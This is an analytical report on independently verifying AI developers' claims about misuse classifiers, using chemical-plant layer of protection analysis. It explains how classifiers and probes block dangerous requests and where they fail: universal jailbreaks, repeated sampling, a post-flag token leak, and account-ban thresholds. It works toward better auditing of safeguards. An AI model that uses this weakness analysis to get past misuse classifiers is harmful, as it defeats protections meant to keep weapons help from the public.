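# Independent verification of AI developers' claims about misuse classifiers

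## Misuse classifiers and how layer of protection analysis counts safeguards

A misuse classifier is a model that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations and blocks or reroutes dangerous requests. Companies that offer large language models use these classifiers mainly to catch requests for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They tend to claim that their classifiers stop most dangerous requests and wrongly block few harmless ones. The company making these claims built the classifier and earns money from the product it protects. Independent verification means that someone else checks the claims, such as a government institute, a private testing organisation or the participants in a public challenge.

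Engineers who design chemical plants and fuel depots have worked on a related problem for decades. To count an alarm or a valve as protection against an explosion, they have to state how often it fails and support the number. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of a triggering event by the failure probabilities of the safeguards. A safeguard must meet certain conditions to be included in the calculation. One condition is that it must be auditable, meaning that inspection, testing and records can validate its function and its claimed failure probability.

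### From the request to the answer

A language model refuses many dangerous requests because its developer trained it to. A misuse classifier is a separate component that can stop an answer the model has already begun to produce. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of models from July 2026, treats trained refusals and classifiers as different layers of one defence. For biology, OpenAI trained the two separately so that they would be less likely to fail on the same requests. Classifiers can stop many attacks that get past trained refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), about 14% of a sample of attack attempts on an Anthropic model succeeded against trained refusals alone, and 0.5% succeeded when input and output classifiers were also running.

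An input classifier first scores the user's request, and the system blocks the request if the score exceeds a threshold. The score is roughly the estimated probability that the request is dangerous. If the request passes, the model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. In the version that Sharma and colleagues built, the output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once that estimate crosses the threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen, so flagging a harmful answer late is a partial failure.

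An answer can look harmless on its own but be plainly harmful as a reply to a particular question. So in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the request first and then keeps scoring the answer together with the request.

Activation classifiers take as input a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing each token, rather than text. Some patterns in these numbers correlate with harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability.

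p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The system averages over recent tokens so that one odd token does not cut off a harmless answer. A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

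Developers can therefore run a probe on all traffic and keep the classifiers that need more compute for suspicious cases. In Anthropic's production design, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then acted on a weighted average of the two scores. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for the two more capable GPT-5.6 models. When an activation classifier flags an answer, the system pauses it while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then blocks or resumes it. All GPT-5.6 conversations also pass through a topic classifier, which sends material related to the restricted domains to a "safety reasoner", a language model that sorts the reply into a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk categories.

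Some systems use a fallback, rerouting a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI leaves this step to the user, who can retry the prompt on a weaker model. Accounts with enough flags may face manual review, stricter blocking or a ban.

The classifier is only one part of this system, and every part has to work. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that works on most dangerous requests in a domain. The classifier had flagged the content correctly, but an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag.

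### Missed requests and false refusals

A classifier can miss a dangerous request, or it can flag a harmless one. The second error is a false refusal, a term that also covers harmless requests which the system sends to a weaker model. How often each happens depends on the threshold. Write s for the score and t for the threshold:

miss rate = P(s < t, given a dangerous request)

false-refusal rate = P(s ≥ t, given a harmless request)

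Lowering the threshold t reduces misses but adds false refusals, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors if some harmless requests score as high as some dangerous ones. Some always will, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence. A better classifier reduces this overlap in scores, which moving the threshold leaves unchanged.

Small percentages matter here because dangerous requests are rare. Take a million requests of which ten are dangerous, and a classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It blocks nine dangerous requests and about a thousand harmless ones. (This is also why developers often read the share of ordinary traffic that a classifier blocks as its false-refusal rate. Nearly all of that traffic is harmless.)

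Developers tend to set a limit on false refusals first and accept the misses that follow. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks in their test set while staying within set limits on false refusals. One limit allowed a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A first-stage classifier that only escalates conversations to a further check can have a much lower threshold, since its false alarms use computing time but don't disrupt users.

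The history of Anthropic's classifiers shows how sharply robustness can trade off against usability. Sharma and colleagues opened a prototype to 405 invited attackers, and it withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. They then built a more usable version, with new thresholds and much more training material on harmless topics, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The invited attackers had tested only the prototype, so the evidence for the second version's robustness came from automated tests on chemical-weapons questions. Neither classifier was shown to combine the prototype's record against human attackers with the second version's small increase in refusals. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported both attack results and refusals on real traffic for a single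 design.

OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-5.6. The cyber safeguards on the model's strongest version block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards did, but they also cause what the company calls friction for benign users.

### The LOPA calculation

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst examines one scenario at a time, consisting of one cause and one consequence. According to *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the analyst uses predefined values for the frequency of the cause and the failure probabilities of the safeguards, then compares the resulting risk with what the company will tolerate. AIChE traces the standard book on LOPA to a 1997 conference of its Center for Chemical Process Safety, which published the book in 2001.

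Layer of protection analysis assigns each safeguard a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. According to *Safeguards and IPLs*, GE Vernova's manual for software that performs these analyses, the program multiplies the PFDs of all qualifying safeguards.

Suppose that the level gauge on a fuel tank fails 0.1 times a year, and that a failed gauge will lead to an overfill unless a safeguard prevents it. The first safeguard is an independent alarm with an operator who responds to it, at a PFD of 0.1. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, gives the same value as the typical assumption for an operator failing to act in a well-designed system. The second safeguard is an automatic shut-off valve with a PFD of 0.01.

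0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents per year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. Now suppose the analyst cannot justify counting the valve. Its PFD becomes 1, and the result is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 accidents per year

or one in a hundred years. The valve is still there and may work perfectly well. What has changed is the credit, the risk reduction that the analysis assigns to a safeguard. Credit is the inverse of the PFD, so the alarm has a credit of 10 and the valve had a credit of 100.

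Analysts also run the calculation backwards. They use the gap between a scenario's frequency and its target frequency to set the PFD required of a new safety system, as *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes. A company that tolerates 0.0001 accidents a year would find that its valve needs a PFD of 0.01, but the calculation would not show whether the valve achieves it.

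The same arithmetic applies to an AI system if the triggering event is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, the first safeguard is trained refusals, and the second is a misuse classifier. The numbers above are illustrative and do not describe any actual model.

### Conditions for credit

An independent protection layer is a safeguard that meets LOPA's conditions and may therefore enter the calculation. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note by a process-safety consultancy, and AIChE's *Spotlight on Safety* name the same three as the minimum:

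- Effectiveness: the safeguard prevents the harmful consequence when it functions as designed.
- Independence: neither the triggering event, nor the failure of another credited safeguard, nor a cause common to both can disable it.
- Auditability: inspection, testing and records can validate its function and its claimed PFD.

CCPS has a longer list of seven attributes, including protection against unauthorised changes and a formal review of every modification. Primatech adds that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another.

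Classifiers are hard to treat as independent safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which is a reason to combine them but falls well short of independence. Cascades have a more basic problem, because multiplying PFDs makes sense only if each safeguard could stop the accident alone. In a cascade, the second classifier receives only what the first one flags, so a miss at either stage is a miss for the whole system. LOPA should therefore count a cascade as one safeguard with one PFD. If each stage independently misses 5% of dangerous requests, the cascade misses nearly 10%, whereas multiplying the two figures would give 0.25%.

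### Why an unchecked figure matters

The process industry has had trouble with this kind of number. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, operators of similar sites sent LOPA studies to the regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them, seven in detail. The studies usually gave the gauge equipment and the operator's response to an alarm a PFD of 0.1, copied from the tables of a technical standard without supporting evidence. They often put gauge failures at about 0.1 a year, with no better support. Many did not show that their safeguards were independent, and only one tested how much its conclusion depended on its inputs.

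In one company's study, the safeguards had PFDs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.42, which multiply to about 0.05. The reviewers thought the three shared too many components. Primatech suggests that a cautious analyst credit only the worst of a set of dependent safeguards, which here would give a figure of 0.42 and an estimated accident frequency about eight times higher. Chambers and colleagues found that much of the arithmetic rested on figures nobody had justified. They worked from paperwork and took the companies' descriptions at face value, so they could not say whether the equipment itself was bad.

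An AI developer's figure is in a weaker position than a valve's, because there is no long record of similar valves to compare it with. It comes from the developer's own tests unless somebody else has run some. And the multiplication passes any error straight through to the result, as the example shows when only the second safeguard changes:

| PFD of the second safeguard | Accidents per year | One accident in |
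| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 (as claimed) | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| 1 (no credit) | 0.01 | 100 years |

The mistake will not show up in the accident record in time to correct it. The chance of going ten years without an accident is about 99.9% in the first row and still about 90% in the last, so an accident-free decade is very weak evidence about which row is correct.

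Low claimed PFDs are also the easiest to get badly wrong. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 dangerous requests, counts ten harmful answers and claims a PFD of 0.01. If the grader, the person or model that judges whether an answer gives harmful help, missed another 20, the measured PFD should have been 0.03 and the estimated accident frequency three times as high.

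## What auditability requires of a safeguard

The auditability condition exists to keep unsupported failure probabilities out of a LOPA calculation. Process-safety texts differ on what it requires. Some require a company to show only that the safeguard can be tested, while others require test results that support the claimed failure probability.

### Definitions

The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) has a separate rule for auditability but covers independence at greater length. Its index lists pages 81 to 88 for independence and only page 88 for auditability.

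Under Primatech's fuller definition, a safeguard is auditable if its design allows periodic checks that it prevents the consequence when it works as designed, achieves its specified PFD, and is currently functional. The systems for design, installation, testing and maintenance must also be in place and working. The Center's longer list of seven attributes instead puts the claimed PFD under integrity and lists the control of modifications separately, so auditability there seems to be mainly a way of checking the other six.

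Bridges and Casarez (2020), in *LOPA in Action*, go further than requiring that a safeguard can be tested. Under their rules, the site must maintain and validate each safeguard periodically and hold data that statistically support its PFD, and someone must audit that work. The two consultants describe their rules as similar to those in the Center's 2015 book on initiating events and independent protection layers, and Bridges was a primary author of the 2001 book.

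The wording is weaker in IEC 61511, the international standard for instrumented safety systems in process plants (the sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state). The British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* describes an auditable protection layer as one "designed to facilitate regular validation of the protective functions". Its annex on layer of protection analysis (LOPA) adds that proof testing (periodic tests for hidden faults) and maintenance are necessary. Neither passage mentions the claimed probability of failure on demand, because the standard covers reliability under separate headings. Both annexes are also "informative", meaning they give guidance, not requirements. IEC (2016) replaced this edition but kept the LOPA annex informative.

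GE Vernova's software manual sets the weakest requirement. In its example, a low-level alarm counts as auditable because somebody can routinely inspect it. The user ticks a box to confirm that the safeguard is testable and verifiable against an industry standard. Once the user has also ticked the other boxes and selected the type of safeguard, the program fills in a stored probability of failure on demand. Administrators can edit the checklist. A company could follow this procedure without ever testing the alarm and get the same figure as a company with ten years of test records.

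The stricter definitions of auditability are more useful for checking a developer's numbers, because an outsider can confirm that a classifier exists and sometimes blocks things without learning how often it fails.

### Effectiveness, audits and auditors

A safeguard can be effective without being auditable. Bridges and Casarez include a worksheet for an accident in which hot, high-pressure liquid flows backwards out of a reactor and bursts a drum. Two check valves in the main line, which let liquid through in one direction only, might well stop the backflow. The worksheet gives them no credit and records that neither has any programme of inspection or testing. The operator gets no credit either, because the drum can rupture within seconds and the operator's response would come too late, even though a site could write down that response, drill it and keep the records.

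Being auditable also differs from having been audited. *IS/IEC 61511-2* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2008), which is identical to the second part of IEC 61511, distinguishes audits from assessments. An auditor works from plant records and determines whether competent people carried out the necessary procedures at the specified intervals. An assessor judges whether the arrangements are adequate for safety. Auditors don't have to make that judgement, although the two jobs often overlap. A plant could therefore pass an audit by performing a useless test on schedule. A new valve with a clear specification and a sound test procedure is auditable before any auditor has visited. Bridges and Casarez give one year as the typical time to the first audit and five years between later ones.

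Auditability also does not depend on who does the auditing. The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows a plant's own staff, regulators, customers and other third parties to audit its safeguards. For AI safeguards, whether there is anything for a verifier to examine is a separate question from how independent the verifier should be.

### Testing a relief valve

A relief valve keeps a vessel from bursting by releasing gas or liquid when the pressure reaches a set level. A table in AIChE's *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*, a chapter of the 2001 book, lists probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) for these valves from the literature and industry, ranging from 0.1 to 0.00001. The book itself uses 0.01, on the assumption that the valve's design basis and its inspection and maintenance procedures are adequate.

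A data sheet in Bridges and Casarez shows what this assumption involves. It defines the failure as the valve not opening far enough at the set pressure to pass the full rated flow. The site must have a document showing that the valve is large enough for the accident in question, and the valve must be in clean service with no history of blockage.

At least every four years, a certified inspector removes the valve and raises the pressure until the valve opens. The inspector records the pressure at which it first opened, examines the inside for corrosion, damage and fouling, and checks that the pipes on either side are clear. The site restores the valve to like-new condition before reinstalling it. The site also documents every inspection and test for the life of the process, including the inspector's credentials.

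A claim about a relief valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) has to include the interval between inspections. Some industry standards allow up to five years, but according to Bridges and Casarez the data do not support a PFD of 0.01 for intervals longer than four years. Some chemical companies test every one or two years. A site that wants to use its own figure instead of the generic one has to show that each valve opens at no more than 21% above its set pressure, with a failure rate below 0.5%.

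A good test of the relief valve can still miss the most likely way for the safeguard to fail. Many relief valves have a manual shut-off valve, called a block valve, in the same line. If a worker leaves the block valve closed after maintenance, the relief valve cannot release pressure. Bridges and Casarez estimate from site data that the probability of this is between 0.01 and 0.04. Adding the relief valve's own PFD of 0.01 gives a total of roughly 0.02 to 0.05. They therefore count the pipes and block valves as part of the safeguard and set its PFD at 0.1, unless the site has auditable documentation that the chance of a closed block valve is much less than 0.01. Two physically identical installations can receive credits of 10 and 100 because only one has this documentation.

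The British Standards Institution text gives an example supported by less evidence. A team assigns a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 to a relief valve that staff have removed and tested once a year for 15 years without finding a blockage. That is a good record, but it cannot establish such a low figure, because a valve that failed one time in ten would pass all 15 tests about a fifth of the time. The 0.01 has to come mostly from experience with many similar valves.

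Modifying a system can make old test results irrelevant. For instrumented systems, the Bureau of Indian Standards text describes configuration management that identifies every device and piece of software by model and version. Staff track the changes that follow faults and audits, guard against unauthorised alterations, and document the authorisation before a device goes into service. The evidence an assessor receives should match the current or approved state of the system, so even a flawless test report on a valve is not enough if the plant has since replaced that valve.

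The plant should also revisit its original assumptions from time to time. If components fail more often than the designers expected, the design may have to change. If conditions that could lead to an accident arise more often than expected, the safeguard may need to be more reliable than the original analysis required.

### An operator who answers an alarm

One of the fuel depots that Chambers and colleagues reviewed receives kerosene and ethanol by ship. Each tank has an independent high-level alarm, wired to the control room and to klaxons at several places, including the jetty. When it sounds, an operator contacts the ship and staff on the site, who stop the ship's pumps and then shut the valves. A technician can test the sensor and the klaxon in much the same way as a relief valve, but the rest of the safeguard consists of the people who respond to the alarm.

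How well people perform depends on the circumstances. The British Standards Institution text gives a trained person a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.0001 under no stress, and between 0.5 and 1 under stress. For an operator's response to an alarm, it gives the usual 0.1, a compromise that may be far too high in calm conditions and far too low in an emergency.

Under the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, a company that claims credit for an alarm should have a written description of the response, enough time for the operator to carry it out, and assurance that the operator will be trained. Meeting these conditions supports a credit of up to 10. A company that claims more has to design the whole chain to the standard, including the sensor, how the alarm appears to the operator, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses.

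Bridges and Casarez also want sites to collect performance data by running drills and recording whether workers took the right action in time. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 requires success in 90% of the recorded cases, and 0.01 requires 99%. Their auditors ask whether each operator practises the response every year, though they concede that this is not yet an industry standard. The auditors also compare recorded response times with the time available before the accident. As a rule of thumb, an action out in the plant needs at least 10 to 20 minutes, and one in the control room needs at least five.

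A drill may not resemble an emergency. An operator who knows that a supervisor is watching, and that no petrol is about to spill, is probably closer to the "no stress" figure than to the other one. Even a long and honest drill record could therefore overstate reliability. According to *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), some companies give no credit to safeguards that depend on people, partly because human error at a site is difficult to measure.

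Although a misuse classifier is software, it is more like a human operator than a pressure relief valve because its response varies with the wording of the request. It may perform well on test requests but less well on hostile ones.

### Auditability as an afterthought

Process engineers complain that companies consider auditability too late. *Auditing IPLs* (Sellers and Schmidt, 2015) observes that by the end of a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), analysts have normally confirmed that the safeguards are effective and independent, but typically have not considered whether they can be audited. Often nobody considers this until the safeguards have to be audited, if they ever are.

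Instrumented safety functions have standards that list audit requirements, and a specification that holds the relevant information. Administrative procedures, mechanical devices and ordinary control functions don't have such a specification, even when the calculation depends on them just as much. Sellers and Schmidt propose a safety critical functions manual for these safeguards. It would generally contain a data sheet for each function, covering its operation, testing, maintenance and training. Writing the manual forces a company to decide what an auditor would need to examine, preferably while it can still change the design.

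Even when the evidence exists, it may be hard to assemble. *Are You Being Honest with Yourself Regarding IPL Integrity?*, a paper from an AIChE conference, describes design data, reliability analyses, test results and response times kept in different places by different owners. Companies don't always link them or keep them current. Fearnley, a consultant, asks how well companies that consider their finished assessments compliant would score in an audit today.

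How long records are kept is another problem. Guidance from after the Buncefield explosion, on the website of the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, sets a one-year minimum for keeping the records needed for periodic reviews of control measures. That may be enough to investigate a recent incident, but Bridges and Casarez specify keeping relief valve records for the life of the process. A site that discarded its records after a year would have little data to calculate a failure rate from.

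Bridges and Casarez say that many companies lack a defined programme for maintaining every credited safeguard and do not audit effectively for one. Their "many" deserves some caution because they give no count and their firm performs such audits for clients. However, Chambers and colleagues, who were not selling audits, found unsupported figures that suggest the same problem.

Bridges and Casarez start their audits from the claims. From each hazard study at a site, the auditor picks at least three scenarios with severe consequences, and from these about five causes and ten safeguards. The auditor then looks for each item in the maintenance system and checks that staff test it at roughly the right interval and did the last test on schedule. For alarms, the auditor also looks for written instructions and drill records. A site with five hazard studies would have about 75 items to trace. This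 method quickly exposes claimed safeguards that have no records, whereas an auditor who started from the maintenance records would see only the equipment that somebody had remembered to include.

### Five questions for classifiers

None of these sources is about AI. The five questions below are this report's own interpretation of them, adapted to misuse classifiers, and not a list issued by a standards body. A poor answer to one question does not show that a classifier works badly, and it need not remove all credit for the classifier. For example, when evidence about a block valve is missing, the relief valve's credit falls from 100 to 10.

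1. Does the developer state the function with a measurable value? One safety function in the Bureau of Indian Standards text is to close a particular valve within five seconds when a particular vessel reaches 100 bar. Anyone with a pressure gauge and a stopwatch can check that. "Blocks most dangerous requests" gives a tester nothing to measure. A testable claim would define the dangerous requests and what counts as a harmful answer, then give a maximum miss rate and a maximum false-refusal rate. Both rates have to come from the same threshold.

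2. Does the test resemble a real demand? The inspector's test puts real pressure on a relief valve, but a drill only approximates an emergency. A list of plainly worded dangerous questions is closer to the drill, since a serious attacker will disguise the request and try again after a refusal. Harmless test requests should also look like what users actually send, including the awkward ones from biologists and security researchers. (Whether a single failure probability makes sense against people who adapt is a harder problem, and one that relief valves do not raise.)

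3. Is the tested item the installed one? For an AI system, the item is the safeguard configuration, the exact combination of model version, classifiers, thresholds and account rules in force at a given time. Testing the classifier alone is like testing a relief valve and ignoring the block valve. It would have missed the implementation error that let text through in Sharma and colleagues' trial. Test results can also belong to an earlier version, as with the human attacks on those researchers' prototype. A developer can change a threshold overnight without any sign that users would notice, so a test report has to identify the configuration, and the developer has to be able to show that it is still in force.

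4. Can someone else inspect the records? Under the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, an assessment team should have access to any information it considers necessary. HSE's *Discipline guidance* calls for testing, installation, commissioning and validation reports on representative safety systems, with the reason why those examples are representative. The equivalent records for a classifier are the test requests, the answers, the grader's decisions and the thresholds, including those from tests that went badly. A percentage in a published document is a result, and an outsider cannot recheck it without the records. Some of this material would help attackers, so a developer may have good reason to show it to only a few people in confidence. Inspection by those few would still count.

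5. Does someone repeat the test at intervals and after changes? The four-year limit for relief valves comes from data on how often valves fail. A classifier does not corrode, but people discover new attacks, so an old result can lose its value even if the developer has changed nothing. Developers have no comparable body of failure records from which to derive an interval. Until they do, a sensible minimum would be to date every claim, retest after each significant change of configuration, and test again when a new kind of attack becomes known.

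## What developers claim and how testers count a failure

Anthropic and OpenAI have reported what share of test attacks got past their classifiers, compared a new safeguard with older ones, and stated how much time people or computers spent looking for a way past. Of these claims, the share of successful attacks most resembles a testable miss rate, but even that depends on which attacks were in the test and who graded the answers.

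### Block rates on a set of attacks

A block rate is the share of test attacks that a safeguard stops. The best-known example comes from Sharma and colleagues' Constitutional Classifiers. According to Business Standard, Anthropic tried 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them, a block rate of 95.6%.

The denominator is 10,000 test prompts, not attackers or dangerous requests from real users. The baseline is the same model protected only by its trained refusals. The test used the second, more usable version of the classifiers, not the prototype.

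The 4.4% is the miss rate of the whole system. Trained refusals alone stopped 14% of the prompts, and the classifiers missed about 5.1% of the remaining 86% (4.4 divided by 86). An analyst who credits trained refusals and classifiers separately in a LOPA calculation needs the 5.1%, since multiplying by 4.4% would count the trained refusals twice.

The distinction matters more for the other pair of figures from Sharma and colleagues, in which 14% of a sample of attack attempts beat trained refusals alone and 0.5% beat the full system. That 0.5% is about a ninth of the 4.4%, but among attacks that beat trained refusals, the classifiers let through about 3.6%, which is close to 5.1%. Most of the difference between 4.4% and 0.5% therefore comes from how strong the attacks were. A developer could improve its published block rate considerably just by adding weak attacks to the test.

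To reproduce the result, an outsider would need the prompts, the model, the classifiers with their thresholds, and the grader with its instructions. The public product is not enough, because a customer can't switch the classifiers off to measure the baseline. The outsider should probably also write new prompts, since the developer may have trained the classifiers on material similar to its own test set.

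Cunningham and colleagues stated their main robustness claim for the 2026 successor in a different form. They reported that in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no single attack method obtained answers to all eight target questions that were comparable in detail to an undefended model's. A method that obtained only seven such answers would not contradict the claim.

The narrowest block rates cover a single technique, as Anthropic's "over 99%" figure for Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026.

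### Relative gains

OpenAI claims that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on previous models, but it doesn't specify which previous models. It also doesn't give the total amount of such activity, so the miss rate can't be calculated from the claim. If the earlier safeguards blocked 9% of the activity, the new ones block 90% and miss 10%, but if the earlier ones blocked 0.5%, the new ones block 5% and miss 95%. If both figures refer to the same activity, the claim implies only that the earlier safeguards blocked at most about a tenth of it.

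The phrase "potentially harmful" is also a problem. Some of the additional blocks may be false refusals caused by a lower threshold. If the classifier's own flags also determine what counts as potentially harmful, lowering the threshold will raise the number of blocks even if the classifier is no better at recognising attacks.

To check the claim, an outsider would need one fixed set of cyber requests, labelled independently of the classifier, and access to both the old and new configurations. The old configuration may be hard to get. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and can differ from the values it published at launch.

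OpenAI's system card also includes a jailbreak evaluation in which simulated attackers adapt over several turns. It can't fill the gap because OpenAI runs it without the full set of production safeguards, so it measures the model's trained refusals. OpenAI calls the results directional rather than definitive.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gives rates with clear denominators. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and labelled the answers automatically. From these labels it forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. That forecast also leaves out the classifiers, but a cyber claim in the same form would at least have a clear denominator.

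### Search effort

OpenAI also reports that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about a month of computing on a thousand A100s.

The 700,000-hour figure measures OpenAI's effort. It doesn't include the number of attempts or their results, so a search that found twenty universal jailbreaks and one that found none could both have taken 700,000 hours. The figure also covers more than one configuration, because OpenAI says that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and retests, and that automated searches will continue during deployment. A fix for a jailbreak found in the first week may have changed the safeguards that the search attacked in the second.

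A claim about search effort would be much more informative if the developer also reported how many attempts the search made, what counted as a success and how many successes it found. Running the same search on a system with known weaknesses would also help, because if it finds nothing there either, its failure against the new safeguards is little evidence that they work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, had such a check, because the search that failed on two companies' models succeeded on two others'. To repeat OpenAI's search, an outsider would need the search program, a similar amount of computing and permission to send huge numbers of attacks without having their account closed. Claims about how many hours human attackers spent without a breach have similar weaknesses, and the attackers' skill is harder to hold constant than a chip's speed.

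### Why a block rate is not a failure probability

Developers' block rates usually refer to single requests, a universal jailbreak is a property of an attack method, and a probability of failure on demand (PFD) refers to someone's entire attempt to get what they need. Results stated in these different terms can differ widely.

Two systems can have the same block rate but different numbers of universal jailbreaks. Suppose testers try 100 attack methods on 100 dangerous questions against each system, and 400 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, so the block rate is 96%. In system A, each method gets answers to four questions, and each question can be answered with four of the methods, so there are no universal jailbreaks. In system B, four methods get answers to all 100 questions and the other 96 get none, so there are four universal jailbreaks.

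Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 of the questions and tries the methods in random order. The developer bans the account after 50 blocked requests. Against system B, the attacker has about a 94% chance of finding a working method before the ban, and that method will then work for all 20 questions. Against system A, the attacker has to search again for each question and would need about 380 blocked requests on average to get all 20 answers, so the ban will almost certainly come first. The PFD is about 0.94 for system B and practically zero for system A.

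Remove the ban, and a patient attacker gets all 20 answers from system A as well, after roughly 400 requests. The PFD is then 1 even though no universal jailbreak exists. (A real attacker may also learn from each refusal, which makes the sums harder.)

The simplest form of persistence is asking again. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for independent attempts that each succeed with probability p:

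P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. At the 4.4% rate in Anthropic's test, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. The actual chance could be lower if a classifier blocks the same request every time, or higher if an attacker improves with practice.

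Nguyen and colleagues also tested repetition on a real model, the small open model Llama 2, with no classifier in front of it. They sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one answer per request, none of their three graders counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, a grader that followed a detailed scoring scheme counted at least one harmful answer for 25 of the 50. Some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, so 50% may be too high, but one refusal was clearly poor evidence that the model would still refuse after many attempts.

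Some testers count a failure when any of several attacks succeeds. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests in which the security company Gray Swan reports how often attackers compromise a model within 15 attacks. These tests cover malicious instructions hidden in material that a model processes, not misuse classifiers. The results range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model. If all attacks were independent and equally strong, the success rates per attack would be about 0.16% and 17%.

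### What counts as universal

Testers agree that a universal jailbreak is reusable, but they set different thresholds for how widely it must work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works on safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, compares it to a recipe that consistently produces accurate harmful information. He says it should also support harmful processes that need many interactions with a model, but he gives no percentage. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes a prompt that could be added to almost any text to unlock restricted answers, whether about cyberattacks, weapons or sexual content. It calls a jailbreak nonuniversal if it works for only one or a few prompts, and has no term for the wide range of jailbreaks between the two.

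In its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI defines an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology. Sharma and colleagues required answers to most of the target questions, about as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues reported on attacks that obtained answers to all eight target questions.

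An attack that gets full answers to seven of eight questions is universal under FAR.AI's rule and Sharma and colleagues' standard, but it does not meet the condition in Cunningham and colleagues' claim. An attack that gets full answers to five of eight passes only the "most" test. A higher threshold therefore makes it easier for a developer to report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but it also makes that claim weaker.

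Results from small sets of questions are noisy. An attack that works 70% of the time falls short of FAR.AI's threshold, but it would succeed on at least seven of eight questions in about a quarter of tests. A tester who tries hundreds of attacks on a short list of questions will find some that pass by luck, and should retest any that pass on new questions.

### Rating how severe a jailbreak is

A yes-or-no threshold also doesn't measure how much an attacker gains, which developers and outside researchers disagree about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, complains that AI companies listen to reports but contest their severity and decide alone when to update a safeguard.

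In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks. It covers cyberattacks only. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. A rater gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

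| Score | Group | 0 means | 3 means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Severity | No improvement on existing models or tools | Cyber capabilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to automate a task |
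| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

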